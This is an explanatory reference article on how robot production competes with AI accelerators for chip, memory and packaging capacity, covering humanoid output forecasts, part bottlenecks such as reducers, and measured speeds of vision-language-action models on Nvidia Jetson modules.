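# Robot fleets and AI accelerators: competition for scarce chip output

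## Which chips a robot shares with AI hardware

Robots and AI data centres both run on chips, some of which come from the same factories, known as fabs. Robots capable of skilled manual work could help build and run fabs, which would make more chips for both robots and AI accelerators, the data-centre processors (such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs) that train and run AI models. The speed of this feedback loop depends partly on how much scarce chip output the robots use. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) expect robots building robots to matter a great deal eventually, but they leave the effect out of their estimates because it would begin only once many capable robots are at work. How much robots and accelerators would compete depends partly on which chips they have in common, and they share only a few types.

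### How a chip is made

A fab starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon, 300 mm across in most modern plants. Over roughly three months and many hundreds of steps, machines lay thin films on the wafer, print patterns on them with light and etch away what the pattern leaves exposed. The finished wafer holds a grid of identical circuits, and a saw cuts it into separate chips, or dies.

The share of dies that work is called the yield. It falls quickly as dies get bigger, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. A common approximation is Y = e^(−AD), where A is the area of the die and D is the number of defects per unit area. With one defect per 10 cm², and allowing for the dies lost at the wafer's round edge, we calculate that a wafer gives about 96 working dies of 400 mm² but only 29 of 800 mm². The defect rate is an assumption because fabs keep their actual rates secret.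 Chip makers recover some of the loss by switching off the faulty blocks and selling the die as a cheaper model.

A node is a generation of chip manufacturing process, labelled in nanometres, although the label no longer matches any real dimension on the chip. Leading-edge nodes, about 5 nm and below, fit the most transistors into a given area and need the most expensive machines. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, dominates production at these nodes. Mature nodes, about 28 nm and above, are used for cheap control chips, sensors and power chips. Many of these products would gain nothing from a denser process because, for example, a transistor that switches 50 amps into a motor can't shrink much.

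DRAM, the memory a computer uses while it runs, also needs its own fabs. It stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor, and three firms (Samsung, SK hynix and Micron) make most of it on dedicated lines. TSMC cannot switch its processor lines to DRAM when memory runs short, but a DRAM maker can move capacity from one type of DRAM to another.

In the last stage, packaging, a plant mounts the die on a small base with electrical contacts. This is cheap and routine for most chips. AI accelerators need advanced packaging, which joins several dies in one unit with very fine wiring between them. The plants that do this have been a separate bottleneck.

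A new fab usually takes two to four years to reach volume production, because its owner must build a clean room, wait for back-ordered lithography machines, install them and then spend months raising the yield. Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot factory in China takes six to nine months to set up. So robot assembly could in principle outgrow its chip supply well before new fabs caught up.

### A humanoid, part by part

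Belančić (2025), in *Humanoid robotics*, a product presentation for the German chip maker Infineon, gives a fairly complete inventory of the electronics in a humanoid: motor control, main control, battery management, charging, power conversion, sensing, connectivity and security. Infineon has an interest in selling parts for each of these functions, so the list includes items that a plain warehouse robot could do without, such as rain detection. But the core items also appear in real machines. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) documents a teardown of the G1, a humanoid from the Chinese firm Unitree. Behind the chest plate is a main board with connectors for sensors and motor drivers. The upper part of the board holds high-current power transistors for the motors, several stages of voltage regulation and a separate fan.

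Most of a robot's chips, by number, sit at or near its joints. In each joint, an encoder measures the angle and another sensor measures the current in the motor's windings. A microcontroller, a small self-contained computer, uses these measurements to work out how to drive the motor. Its signals are too weak to switch the power transistors, called MOSFETs, that feed current to the windings, so a gate driver amplifies them. Analog Devices (ADI), an American company that sells chips for these tasks, says robots need current, position and torque control at every joint, plus touch sensing wherever they make contact. Humanoids typically have 20 to 40 geared joints, and each needs its own set of motor-control chips.

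The table below sorts the main parts by the kind of line that makes them.

| Part | Job in the robot | Production line | Does AI hardware use that line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main processor | Runs vision, planning and control models | Leading-edge logic in advanced robots | Yes, the same wafers |
| LPDDR memory | Holds the models while they run | DRAM fabs | Yes, for server LPDDR and, after a switch, for HBM |
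| Storage | Keeps software, maps and logs | NAND flash fabs | Yes, for data-centre drives |
| Cameras | See | Image-sensor lines, largely at mature nodes | Hardly at all |
| Inertial sensors | Track tilt and acceleration for balance | MEMS lines, which etch tiny moving parts in silicon | No |
| Joint encoders | Measure joint angles | Mature-node sensor lines | No |
| Microcontrollers | Run motor loops and safety checks | Mostly mature nodes | Slightly, for housekeeping in servers |
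| Motor drives | Switch current into the motors | Power-chip lines, in silicon or gallium nitride | Partly, for server power supplies |
| Battery management | Monitors and balances the cells | Mature analogue lines | Slightly, for backup batteries |

Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes 7 billion cameras and 31 billion MEMS sensors a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of the cameras. The supply of encoders is less secure. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* puts encoders, inertial units and some real-time control electronics in a middle tier of risk, because suppliers make them at scale for other industries but would have to adapt them heavily for humanoids. The need to adapt them could well hold up a robot maker, but it has little to do with AI data centres, which buy almost none of these parts.

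The mature-node chips on the list are also worth a modest amount per robot. Infineon estimates that a humanoid contains about $500 of semiconductors. That figure almost certainly doesn't include a top-end main processor, since NVIDIA's leading robot module launched at $2,999 each in orders of a thousand.

### Three degrees of sharing

Robots compete with accelerators most directly through their main processors. If both chips use the same TSMC node and the line is full, each wafer of robot processors means one fewer wafer of accelerators. This applies only to robots with leading-edge processors, however. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Jetson Thor Targets Advanced Humanoid Applications* notes that Nvidia's newest robot development kit costs $3,499, against $1,499 for the previous generation, Orin, and that makers of humanoids for simple tasks may keep to the cheaper chips. Samsung makes Orin on an 8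 nm process that current data-centre accelerators do not use, so a fleet of Orin robots would not take up TSMC's leading-edge capacity.

Robots also need memory, where their overlap with AI hardware is looser but possibly more troublesome. They use LPDDR, a low-power DRAM also found in phones, cars and, increasingly, AI servers. Accelerators mostly use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked DRAM dies. The two are not interchangeable, but the same companies make both on similar equipment and can shift wafers towards whichever pays better. HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM, so each extra gigabyte of HBM displaces roughly three gigabytes of LPDDR.

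According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's exposure to Asian supply chains for components hits 90%*, Nvidia brought forward the end of production for two older robot modules, the TX2 and Xavier, because it could no longer get enough LPDDR4, the previous generation of low-power memory. Samsung had moved away from making it, and AI demand had drawn memory capacity towards products with higher margins. AI servers have very little use for LPDDR4, so the case shows that two products can compete for switchable capacity without sharing a component. Flash storage is similar, since a NAND fab can supply chips for drives in either robots or data centres.

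Most sensors, microcontrollers and battery chips are linked to AI hardware only because their makers sell to both industries or buy the same inputs. An AI boom can still affect these parts, for example by raising the price of blank wafers or keeping test equipment and engineers busy. Within this group, power chips come closest to real competition, because a server's power supply uses silicon and gallium nitride transistors related to those in a motor drive, and the same firms sell both. The voltages, designs and production steps often differ, so an order for server parts does not automatically reduce the supply of transistors for robots. Suppliers can also add capacity for these chips without waiting for leading-edge lithography machines.

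### Why packaging overlaps less

Robots with AI processors mostly would not compete for the advanced packaging that has limited accelerator output, because of the memory they use.

HBM is fast because each stack of the current type exchanges data over 1,024 lines at once. Wiring that dense won't fit on an ordinary circuit board, so the stacks have to sit very close to the processor on a base with very fine wiring. TSMC's process for this is CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart, found that Nvidia's data-centre Blackwell accelerator has two large processor dies joined by CoWoS-L, a version with small silicon bridges in the base. Semiconductor Digest, covering the same teardown, reported eight HBM stacks around the processor dies, each with eight 3 GB DRAM dies, for 192 GB in all.

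A robot module is much simpler. Nvidia's current top model, the Jetson T5000 in the Jetson Thor family, has one Blackwell-generation GPU and a set of Arm processor cores. In the data sheet, NVIDIA (2026) specifies 128 GB of LPDDR5X memory as eight 16 GB units on a 256-bit connection. Eight HBM stacks have 8,192 data lines, 32 times as many. Conventional wiring can carry 256 lines, so the module needs neither HBM nor CoWoS, and Tom's Hardware confirms that none of Nvidia's robot and car products uses CoWoS. Nvidia is not the only company to use LPDDR5X this way. *VLA-HWBench* (2026), a speed test of robot-control models, compares the Thor module with an AMD processor that also has 128 GB of LPDDR5X, at nearly the same bandwidth.

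A chip that uses LPDDR memory can still need advanced packaging. Nvidia's GB10, the chip in its DGX Spark desktop computer, uses LPDDR5X, but Nvidia split it into two dies, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB10 Superchip SOC* describes advanced packaging that joins them. Yole Group's teardown, *Technology, Process and Cost*, identifies the packaging as CoWoS-R, a cheaper variant of CoWoS. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Drive Thor Chips Set for Robust Growth in 2025* (2024) cited a report that the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek planned to reserve CoWoS-R capacity for car chips. Current Jetson modules don't need advanced packaging, but robots would begin to need some if their processors grew large enough that designers started splitting them into multiple dies.

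Robot modules do need a lot of DRAM. By a calculation made for this reference, which assumes that HBM takes three times as much wafer area per gigabyte as LPDDR, the 192 GB of HBM on a data-centre Blackwell accelerator uses as much DRAM wafer area as 576 GB of LPDDR. The 128 GB in a T5000 is 22% of that, so the memory for four or five top-end robot modules takes about as much wafer area as the memory for one such accelerator. Later accelerators carry more HBM, which makes the robot module's share smaller, but a robot module clearly relies more heavily on memory production lines than on packaging plants.

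### The Jetson Thor modules

The T5000 is a reasonable reference case because serious robot makers are building on it. NVIDIA (2025) named Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics, Figure and Amazon Robotics among the early adopters of Thor. The T5000 is also the top model in the Thor family, in which memory now varies eightfold. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Announces Expanded Jetson Thor Lineup with Mid-Range T3000 and T2000 Modules* describes two smaller models due in early 2027, which NVIDIA is introducing partly because memory has become expensive.

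| | T2000 | T3000 | T4000 | T5000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm processor cores | 6 | 8 | 12 | 14 |
| GPU cores | 1,024 | 1,536 | 1,536 | 2,560 |
| LPDDR5X memory | 16 GB | 32 GB | 64 GB | 128 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 137 GB/s | 273 GB/s | 273 GB/s | 273 GB/s |
| Peak AI speed (4-bit, sparse), trillion operations per second | 400 | 865 | 1,200 | 2,070 |
| Power | not announced | about 65 W | 40–70 W, maximum 90 W | 40–130 W |
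| Release | early 2027 | early 2027 | early 2026 | August 2025 |

The "sparse" speeds assume the chip can skip half of the arithmetic because the numbers involved are zero. Without skipping, the T5000 reaches 1,035 trillion operations a second. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Brings Greater Intelligence to Robotics with Jetson Thor* (2025) gives the lower power limits of 40 W, while NVIDIA's data sheet lists preset modes from 70 W upwards and the absolute maximums.

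The T3000 has the same memory bandwidth as the T5000 but a quarter of the capacity. Nvidia is promoting it as similar in performance for the many AI models whose speed is limited mainly by memory bandwidth. A robot maker whose software fits in 32 GB can therefore cut its DRAM needs by three quarters and lose little speed. Choosing a smaller module reduces its use of processor silicon much less, because all four modules use the same Thor chip with different parts enabled. A T2000 takes up as much leading-edge wafer as a T5000, except where Nvidia can use a flawed die that it would otherwise have thrown away.

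Even with the module's very powerful central processor, a robot still needs cheap chips around it. The module has only 64 MB of flash for start-up, and the robot maker adds a separate drive. It accepts up to six cameras directly (more through shared connections), but the cameras, motor drives and battery chips all come from elsewhere. In the car version of the development kit, NVIDIA (2025) pairs Thor with 256 GB of flash storage and a separate Renesas microcontroller for safety.

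Sources disagree about which process node Thor uses. Tom's Hardware says Thor is made on TSMC's 3 nm process and competes there with data-centre Blackwell GPUs. That cannot be right for the Blackwell that TechInsights took apart, whose two dies were made on a 4 nm process. In December 2024, TrendForce cited a report in the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times that Nvidia planned to make the Thor family at 4 nm. When the robot module went on sale, Nystedt (2025) relayed a media report that it used 4 nm. The 3 nm figure may come from confusion with the GB10, another small Blackwell chip with LPDDR5X. TechInsights' *NVIDIA GB10 Superchip (from DGX Spark) Floorplan Analysis* (2026) lists that chip's GPU die as 3 nm, but it is a different die from Thor's.

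Thor is probably a 4 nm chip, though both reports supporting this are second-hand and neither is based on a physical examination. If so, it uses the same TSMC lines as data-centre Blackwell, whereas a 3 nm Thor would compete with the newer accelerators that have moved to that process. Thor is a leading-edge chip either way, so a robot maker that wants to avoid competing with accelerators for capacity has to pick an older processor.

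## How many robots a year the supply of parts allows

Robots can take a large share of scarce chips only if factories can build a lot of robots. Factories already do, if "robot" is defined broadly. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made about 33 million wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners, and 16 million drones in 2025, but very few of these carry anything like a Jetson Thor. Factories made far fewer of the machines that might one day help build a fab: about 570,000 robotic arms, 81,000 four-legged robots and 16,000 humanoids that year.

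### Humanoid output in 2025 and 2026

The humanoid figure is only approximate. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* agrees with the Epoch AI estimate. But Fortune (2026) cited a count of just over 13,000 by the research firm Omdia, and Interact Analysis' *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* puts production above 20,000, with only about a tenth of the machines in real-world use.

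The counts for 2026 differ even more. For the first half of the year, TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) gives about 19,100 worldwide, and Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) gives over 22,000. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) reports nearly 25,000 from the research firm IDC. A Chinese industry body announced more than 40,000 for China alone, but Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) notes that it did not disclose how it counted. A looser definition of "humanoid" seems to explain the gap better than a count of robots built instead of sold. The gap is too wide for that, since Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215.

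Counterpoint's series is the most useful here because its 2025 figure matches Epoch AI's and it runs into the autumn. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports Counterpoint's count of over 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter and over 38,000 in the year so far. Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 in all of 2026, about three times the 2025 total. That would mean a doubling roughly every seven months, slightly slower than the six-month doubling that Denain and Rivière found for 2022 to 2025.

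They regarded that trend as anomalous, because it started from almost nothing and most buyers wanted humanoids for research or marketing. Counterpoint found that entertainment, data collection and research still accounted for more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026, compared with 13% for manufacturing and 5% for warehouses and logistics. (TechNode puts industrial and commercial uses above 70%, presumably because it counts robots rented out for shows as commercial.) Shipments are growing, but the growth doesn't yet reflect demand for robot labour.

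### What a sudden jump in demand could do

Denain and Rivière asked how fast output could rise if robots became able to do most manual work, so that demand was close to unlimited and money was no obstacle. They first looked at six historical shocks. The table gives their figures for annual growth before and after each shock, where 2.8 means that each year's output was 2.8 times the previous year's. The final column, calculated for this reference, divides the figure after the shock by the figure before it.

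| Case | Growth before | Growth after | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | about 4.7 |
| First-person-view drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | about 1.7 |

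For the most comparable cases, which exclude rubber and drones, they settle on an acceleration of 1.4 to 2.2. They assume that the shock comes at the end of 2027, when the world is making about 200,000 humanoids a year and output is doubling every nine months. The 2026 data fit that starting point fairly well. Third-quarter shipments were equivalent to 64,000 a year, and we calculate that if this rate doubles every nine months, it will pass 200,000 in about November 2027.

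If output doubles every nine months, it grows by a factor of 2.5 each year. An acceleration of 1.4 raises that factor to 3.5, which compounds to about 9 million humanoids a year after three years. An acceleration of 2.2 gives about 34 million. Denain and Rivière put the range at 10 to 30 million by the end of 2030.

A multiplier from the history of tanks can't show whether the factories or the parts could be found, so a bottom-up estimate is also needed. Building factories would delay production more than limit it. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial cars in eight months, new plants in the West usually take two years or more, and refitting an American car plant takes six to ten months. RoboFab, a humanoid factory belonging to the American company Agility Robotics, has 70,000 square feet of floor space and a target of 10,000 robots a year. If its true capacity is 60% of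 that target, it would make about 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year, close to a car plant's 0.1 cars per square foot. At that density, ten million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet, or some 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 to 120,000 staff. RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, so the density is a guess about a mature plant and could be far off.

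### Which parts run out first

Denain and Rivière divided the world's yearly output of each part by the number in one robot, and found that the scarcest parts were reducers, the precision gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. Planetary reducers suit heavily loaded joints such as the hip. Manufacturers make about 3 million of them a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids with six each. They also make about 2 million cycloidal reducers a year, which are common in elbows. Each humanoid uses four, so the limit is again 500,000.

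The first column of figures below comes from the study, except for the camera figure. The other columns, calculated for this reference, show how many times the world's present output robots would need at four levels of robot production.

| Part | Humanoids a year from present output | 1 million | 10 million | 100 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary or cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 2 | 20 | 200 | 2,000 |
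| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| High-resolution encoders | 1.25 million | 0.8 | 8 | 80 | 800 |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 0.8 | 8 | 80 | 800 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 0.7 | 7 | 67 | 670 |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 0.3 | 3 | 27 | 270 |
| Servo motors | 4.5 million | 0.2 | 2 | 22 | 220 |
| Cameras, at six per robot | 1.2 billion | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

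The ceilings assume that robot makers get the entire world supply of a part, which they won't, because industrial arms and machine tools need many of the same parts. Humanoids also compete for parts with four-legged robots, whose own ceiling is 750,000 a year. If each type got half of the planetary reducers, there would be enough for 250,000 humanoids and 375,000 four-legged robots a year.

On the other hand, reducer makers can expand. They work to tolerances of micrometres rather than the nanometres of chipmaking, and they don't need clean rooms. Given current expansion plans, Denain and Rivière think it reasonable to expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030, and they think a demand shock could raise it 10- to 30-fold. But their reference humanoid has fairly simple hands. If makers move to very dexterous ones, with dozens of actuators each, the number of reducers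 per robot could triple or more, which would offset some of the growth in output.

Considering factories and reducers together, they call 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year "clearly achievable" by the end of 2030. They consider 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and several waves of factories open on time, while more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. These estimates are lower than the range based on history, mostly because building capacity would take up much of 2028, leaving about two years of full-speed production.

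Humanoid.guide (2026), a trade guide, names the tightest bottleneck through 2027 and 2028 as the grinding of threads for planetary roller screws, rather than the supply of reducers. These screws turn a motor's rotation into a straight push, and the guide puts them at about 20% of the cost of a robot's parts. Denain and Rivière's ceiling for the screws is three times as high as for reducers, but they describe many of their figures as probable lower bounds because manufacturers publish little about production. Either way, the first parts to run short are mechanical, and robot makers can respond by designing robots that use fewer of them.

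Market forecasts for 2030 are much lower than these supply estimates. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) predicts just over 510,000 humanoids, TechNode reports a projection of 500,000, and Omdia, according to Fortune, thinks shipments of advanced robots could pass a million a year in the early 2030s. These forecasters are predicting sales, while Denain and Rivière assume that robots become extremely useful and estimate how many industry could then deliver. Forecasts in this market have also gone out of date quickly. *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for Chinese shipments in 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000. But if IDC is right, manufacturers already plan to make more than enough reducers, and robots would still account for a very small share of chip demand in 2030.

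### Encoders and the chips inside them

Ordinary sensors would stay plentiful far beyond a million robots a year. With six cameras each, 100 million humanoids a year would use 9% of the cameras made today, while about a billion would require camera makers to nearly double their output. With ten MEMS sensors each, an assumption made for this reference, a billion robots a year would need about a third of present MEMS output.

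Encoders look much more limiting, with a ceiling of 1.25 million humanoids a year. But that ceiling is for finished high-resolution encoders. Each typically contains a small sensor chip and a magnet or finely marked disc, and the manufacturer has to align and calibrate the assembly. The published figure doesn't include a separate limit for the chip.

A rough calculation for this reference suggests that encoder chips would not limit robot production. Suppose a humanoid has 30 joints with two encoders each, and each encoder needs a 5 mm² sensor chip. Each robot then needs 300 mm² of silicon. After losses, a 300 mm wafer would supply about 200 robots, so a million robots a year would take 5,000 wafers. A mature-node fab that processes 40,000 wafers a month could make them with about 1% of its capacity, and a billion robots a year would take roughly ten such fabs. The chip size is a guess, but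 it would have to be too small by a factor of ten or more to change the conclusion for a few million robots. A shortage of encoders would most likely come from limited capacity for precision assembly and calibration, which AI hardware production does not use. Torque sensors are probably similar, since they measure how a carefully machined piece of metal deforms under load.

### Processors and memory

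The study's published tables give no ceiling for processors or memory, the two parts that a robot most clearly shares with AI accelerators. The nearest entry is motion controllers, which are also finished units. The 500,000 figure therefore reflects only the supply of gearboxes, and doesn't show whether a robot maker with enough gearboxes could also get enough leading-edge chips. Denain and Rivière mention chips as a possible constraint only for drones, after propellers. They think the world could make 100 to 200 million drones a year by the end of 2030 without hitting hard limits, so the first 100 million robots a year that need AI processors might well be drones.

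The omission is more serious because fabs take years to build. If demand jumped at the end of 2027, fabs started in response would reach volume production between late 2029 and late 2031. Most of the chips for a surge ending in 2030 would have to come from fabs that already existed or were under construction when demand jumped, while reducer makers could expand production within the period. A part that isn't scarce at 16,000 robots a year could become scarce at 10 million simply because its makers are the slowest to expand.

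Cheaper robots would not solve the problem of scarce chips. Humanoid.guide expects the cost of a robot's parts to fall by 77% by 2045, while semiconductors' share of that cost rises from 5% to 24%. If both forecasts are right, the chips in each robot will cost about 10% more than they do now.

All such estimates depend on an assumed parts list. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, told the US government that estimating demand for robots and their components is "nearly impossible" without a standard parts list and better supply-chain data. Denain and Rivière's ceilings are probably good enough to rank the mechanical parts, but a change in the robot's design could raise or lower any one ceiling several-fold.

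### A billion robots from car plants

In *How quickly could robots scale up?* (January 2025), Benjamin Todd reached a far higher number with a shorter calculation. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kg each comes to 135 billion kg. A humanoid weighs about 80 kg, so if car plants could convert half of that capacity to robots, they would make about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds to a billion. He thinks the conversion might take under five years, citing the car companies that switched to making planes and tanks in the Second World War.

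He argues that robots would be in demand because they would be very cheap to run. If costs fall 20% with each doubling of output, as they did for solar power, a thousandfold increase in output would cut the price of a $100,000 humanoid to about $10,000, or $0.40 an hour over three years of continuous work. With billions of people in physical jobs, he thinks demand could quickly reach a billion robots a year.

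The weak point of Todd's estimate is that it measures manufacturing capacity by mass. A car usually has one gearbox, while Denain and Rivière's humanoid has 22 precision reducers, judging by their ceilings. A billion humanoids would need 22 billion reducers, and only about 17 million are made today. Measuring capacity by floor space also produces a much lower estimate. At 0.1 cars per square foot, 90 million cars imply about 900 million square feet of plant. At 0.09 humanoids per square foot, the same buildings would produce about 80 million robots, less than a tenth of Todd's figure. That is probably too low, since a mature line should be able to produce more of a machine with a twentieth of a car's mass. Still, neither estimate is very reliable, because the result changes about tenfold depending on whether capacity is measured by mass or floor space.

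Todd acknowledges that some other input could become the bottleneck, "such as a particular type of sensor". In his slower case, nobody converts the car plants, and output doubles every year from 10,000 robots and reaches a billion after 17 years. Denain and Rivière's upper plausible figure is 10 million at the end of 2030. If output doubled every year from there, it would pass 100 million robots a year in 2034 and a billion in 2037.

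Neither Todd's calculation nor Denain and Rivière's includes robots that build robots, but Todd guesses that a scale-up run by superintelligent AI could go two to ten times faster than past ones. With faster assembly, robot makers would need millions of processors sooner, and fabs would have less time to prepare.

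## How much computing a robot needs, measured on real hardware

How powerful a processor each robot needs depends on the AI model that controls it and on whether that model runs in the robot or in a data centre. In 2026, several groups measured how fast such models run on Nvidia's Jetson modules. Their results for the same model on the same module differ by a factor of up to nine, mostly because of differences in software.

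### From camera images to motor commands

Most new robot models are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. One of the most widely used is π0.5, from the American company Physical Intelligence. Its vision encoder first converts each image into 256 tokens, the units a language model processes. A language model with about 2 billion parameters then reads all the tokens in one pass. Finally, a much smaller network, the action expert, starts from random numbers and refines them over ten steps into a series of movements called an action chunk.

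Because a chunk may hold 50 movements, a robot can carry out 20 or 30 commands a second while its model runs only once or twice, but the later movements are based on an old image. *Beyond LLM Serving* (Jung, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 43,200 simulated task attempts with four models. The robot doesn't have to wait between chunks if the model starts planning the next one while the robot is still carrying out the last. Planning ahead this way made the robots up to 3.9 times as fast, but in the worst case it cut their success rate by 56 percentage points.

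A robot may also need a second, slower model. *ROSA* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) describes a factory robot in which a large vision-language model breaks a job, such as packing an assembly kit, into small steps, and a fast VLA carries out each step. The larger model runs perhaps once for every ten or more calls to the VLA. Two more models may monitor for collisions and check whether the task succeeded.

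### Speed and power on Jetson modules

*VLA-HWBench* has the widest set of timings. It ran 18 open models on the Jetson T5000, using the same simulated scene for all of them and the ordinary software from each model's developers. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Parameters, billions | How it produces movements | Movements per call | Time per call | Time per movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
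| X-VLA | 0.9 | Refines a chunk | 30 | 77 ms | 3 ms |
| GR00T N1.7 | 3.1 | Refines a chunk | 16 | 119 ms | 7 ms |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7.7 | Whole chunk in one pass | 8 | 250 ms | 31 ms |
| π0.5 | 4.1 | Refines a chunk | 50 | 405 ms | 8 ms |
| MolmoAct2-Think | 5.5 | Reasons first, then acts | 10 | 4,457 ms | 446 ms |
| VLA-0 | 3.8 | One token at a time | 8 | 6,293 ms | 787 ms |

The simulated robot arm used one movement every 50 ms, and only 10 of the 19 configurations (one model ran in two versions) kept up. Model size explained just 9% of the variation in speed on the Jetson. VLA-0 is only slightly larger than GR00T N1.7 but took 53 times as long, because it generates its movements as 208 tokens, one after another.

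The older Orin module is much slower. Jung and colleagues measured 304 to 2,603 ms per call on it. In *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs* (2026), Zhou, Chen and colleagues ran π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on several chips. A call took 921 ms on Orin, 246 ms on Thor and 102 ms on an RTX 4090, a desktop graphics card. *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026) estimates that running π0.5 five times a second already approaches or exceeds Orin's capacity.

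That weakens the case for using Orin to avoid competing for leading-edge wafers. Orin handles about one call a second, so it suits slow or predictable work. A robot that handles unfamiliar objects at a useful pace probably needs a Thor-class chip or a link to a data centre.

Computing also takes a noticeable share of a robot's power. In *LoopQ*, Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin (2026) measured 14.7 joules for the whole Thor module for each 186 ms call to π0.5. We calculate that this is 79 W if the calls run back to back, or about 15 W above idle draw at one call a second. Jiang and colleagues report that the humanoid Figure 02 runs for about five hours on a 2.25 kWh battery, and that its two on-board GPUs use up to half of the power. That would be up to 225 W.

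### Why memory speed runs out before memory size

A parameter takes two bytes of memory at 16 bits, one byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits. The version of π0.5 in *LoopQ* has 3.36 billion parameters (the release in the table above loads 4.14 billion), which should take 6.7 GB at 16 bits, 3.4 GB at 8 bits and 1.7 GB at 4 bits. The actual files were 6.7 GB, 4.0 GB and 2.4 to 2.7 GB. The 8-bit and 4-bit files were larger than calculated because the action expert and a few other parts stayed at 16 bits.

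All of these are small next to the T5000's 128 GB. Even the largest models in the *BitVLA* (2025) comparison, with 8.5 billion parameters, use only 17 GB of memory at 16 bits. A T3000 with 32 GB could hold any of them. A robot maker that buys 128 GB today is mostly getting room for a planner, several models at once, or larger models later.

Memory also limits speed, because the processor has to fetch the parameters every time it uses them. The T5000 can fetch 273 GB a second. At 16 bits, the vision and language parts of π0.5 take up about 5.9 GB, which takes 21 ms to fetch once. The action expert takes up only 0.86 GB, but the processor fetches it again for each of the ten refinement steps, which adds 31 ms. By this calculation, a call to the model takes at least about 53 ms, however fast the chip's arithmetic, even though the model fills only 5% of the memory. A model that filled all 128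 GB would take almost half a second to fetch once.

Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026), in *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, used a more detailed model of both arithmetic and memory and got nearly the same result for π0, 52.6 ms on Thor. Their model assumes perfect software. On an RTX 4090, a carefully tuned program reached 73% to 83% of the predicted speed.

Vishwanathan, Subramanian and Raghunathan (2026), in *Characterizing VLA Models*, ran MolmoAct-7B, which reasons one token at a time, on two generations of Jetson, Orin and Thor. Thor has five times Orin's computing power but only 1.3 times its memory bandwidth, and the model ran 1.4 times as fast on it. Bandwidth isn't always the main limit, though, since Zhou and colleagues found that π0 ran 3.7 times as fast on Thor. π0's language model handles hundreds of tokens in each pass, so the processor does a lot of arithmetic with each parameter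 it fetches, and on Orin computing power was the limit. π0's action expert handles far fewer tokens at a time, and memory limits its speed on every chip Zhou and colleagues profiled.

### What happens with fewer bits

Quantisation, or storing a model's numbers in fewer bits, reliably saves memory. On Thor, Bukhari and colleagues cut the memory used by π0.5 from 7.2 GiB to about 3.4 GiB by storing most of it at 4 bits. But each call then took 213 to 260 ms instead of 186 ms and used about 15% to 20% more energy.

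*VLA-HWBench* found instead that low-bit storage cut a π0.5 call on Thor from 73 to 44 ms. The two results are compatible because the tests compressed different parts of the model. Bukhari and colleagues left the action expert at 16 bits. Memory limits the speed of that part, so they saved no time there, and the chip had to do extra work to unpack or convert numbers in the rest of the model. The software that reached 44 ms stored the action expert at 8 bits and much of the language model at 4, in formats that Thor can multiply directly.

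That software also merges many small operations into a few large ones, but such software existed for only two of the 18 models. Merging operations and compiling the model together gave a larger speedup than lowering the precision did. In this series of tests, π0.5 started at 318 ms and ended up 7.2 times as fast, with quantisation contributing a factor of 1.6. *FoldQuantVLA* (2026) similarly attributes 83% to 92% of its time savings to compilation.

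It is harder to establish whether a compressed model still does its job. Most studies use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves objects, and good models already succeed in 93% to 98% of attempts. Over more than 180,000 attempts, Bukhari and colleagues found almost no loss at 4 bits on the standard tasks. When they changed conditions such as the camera angle, lighting and instruction wording, simple rounding to 4 bits caused no measurable loss for π0.5, but two methods designed specifically for robots lowered success rates by 2.3 to 4.9 percentage points.

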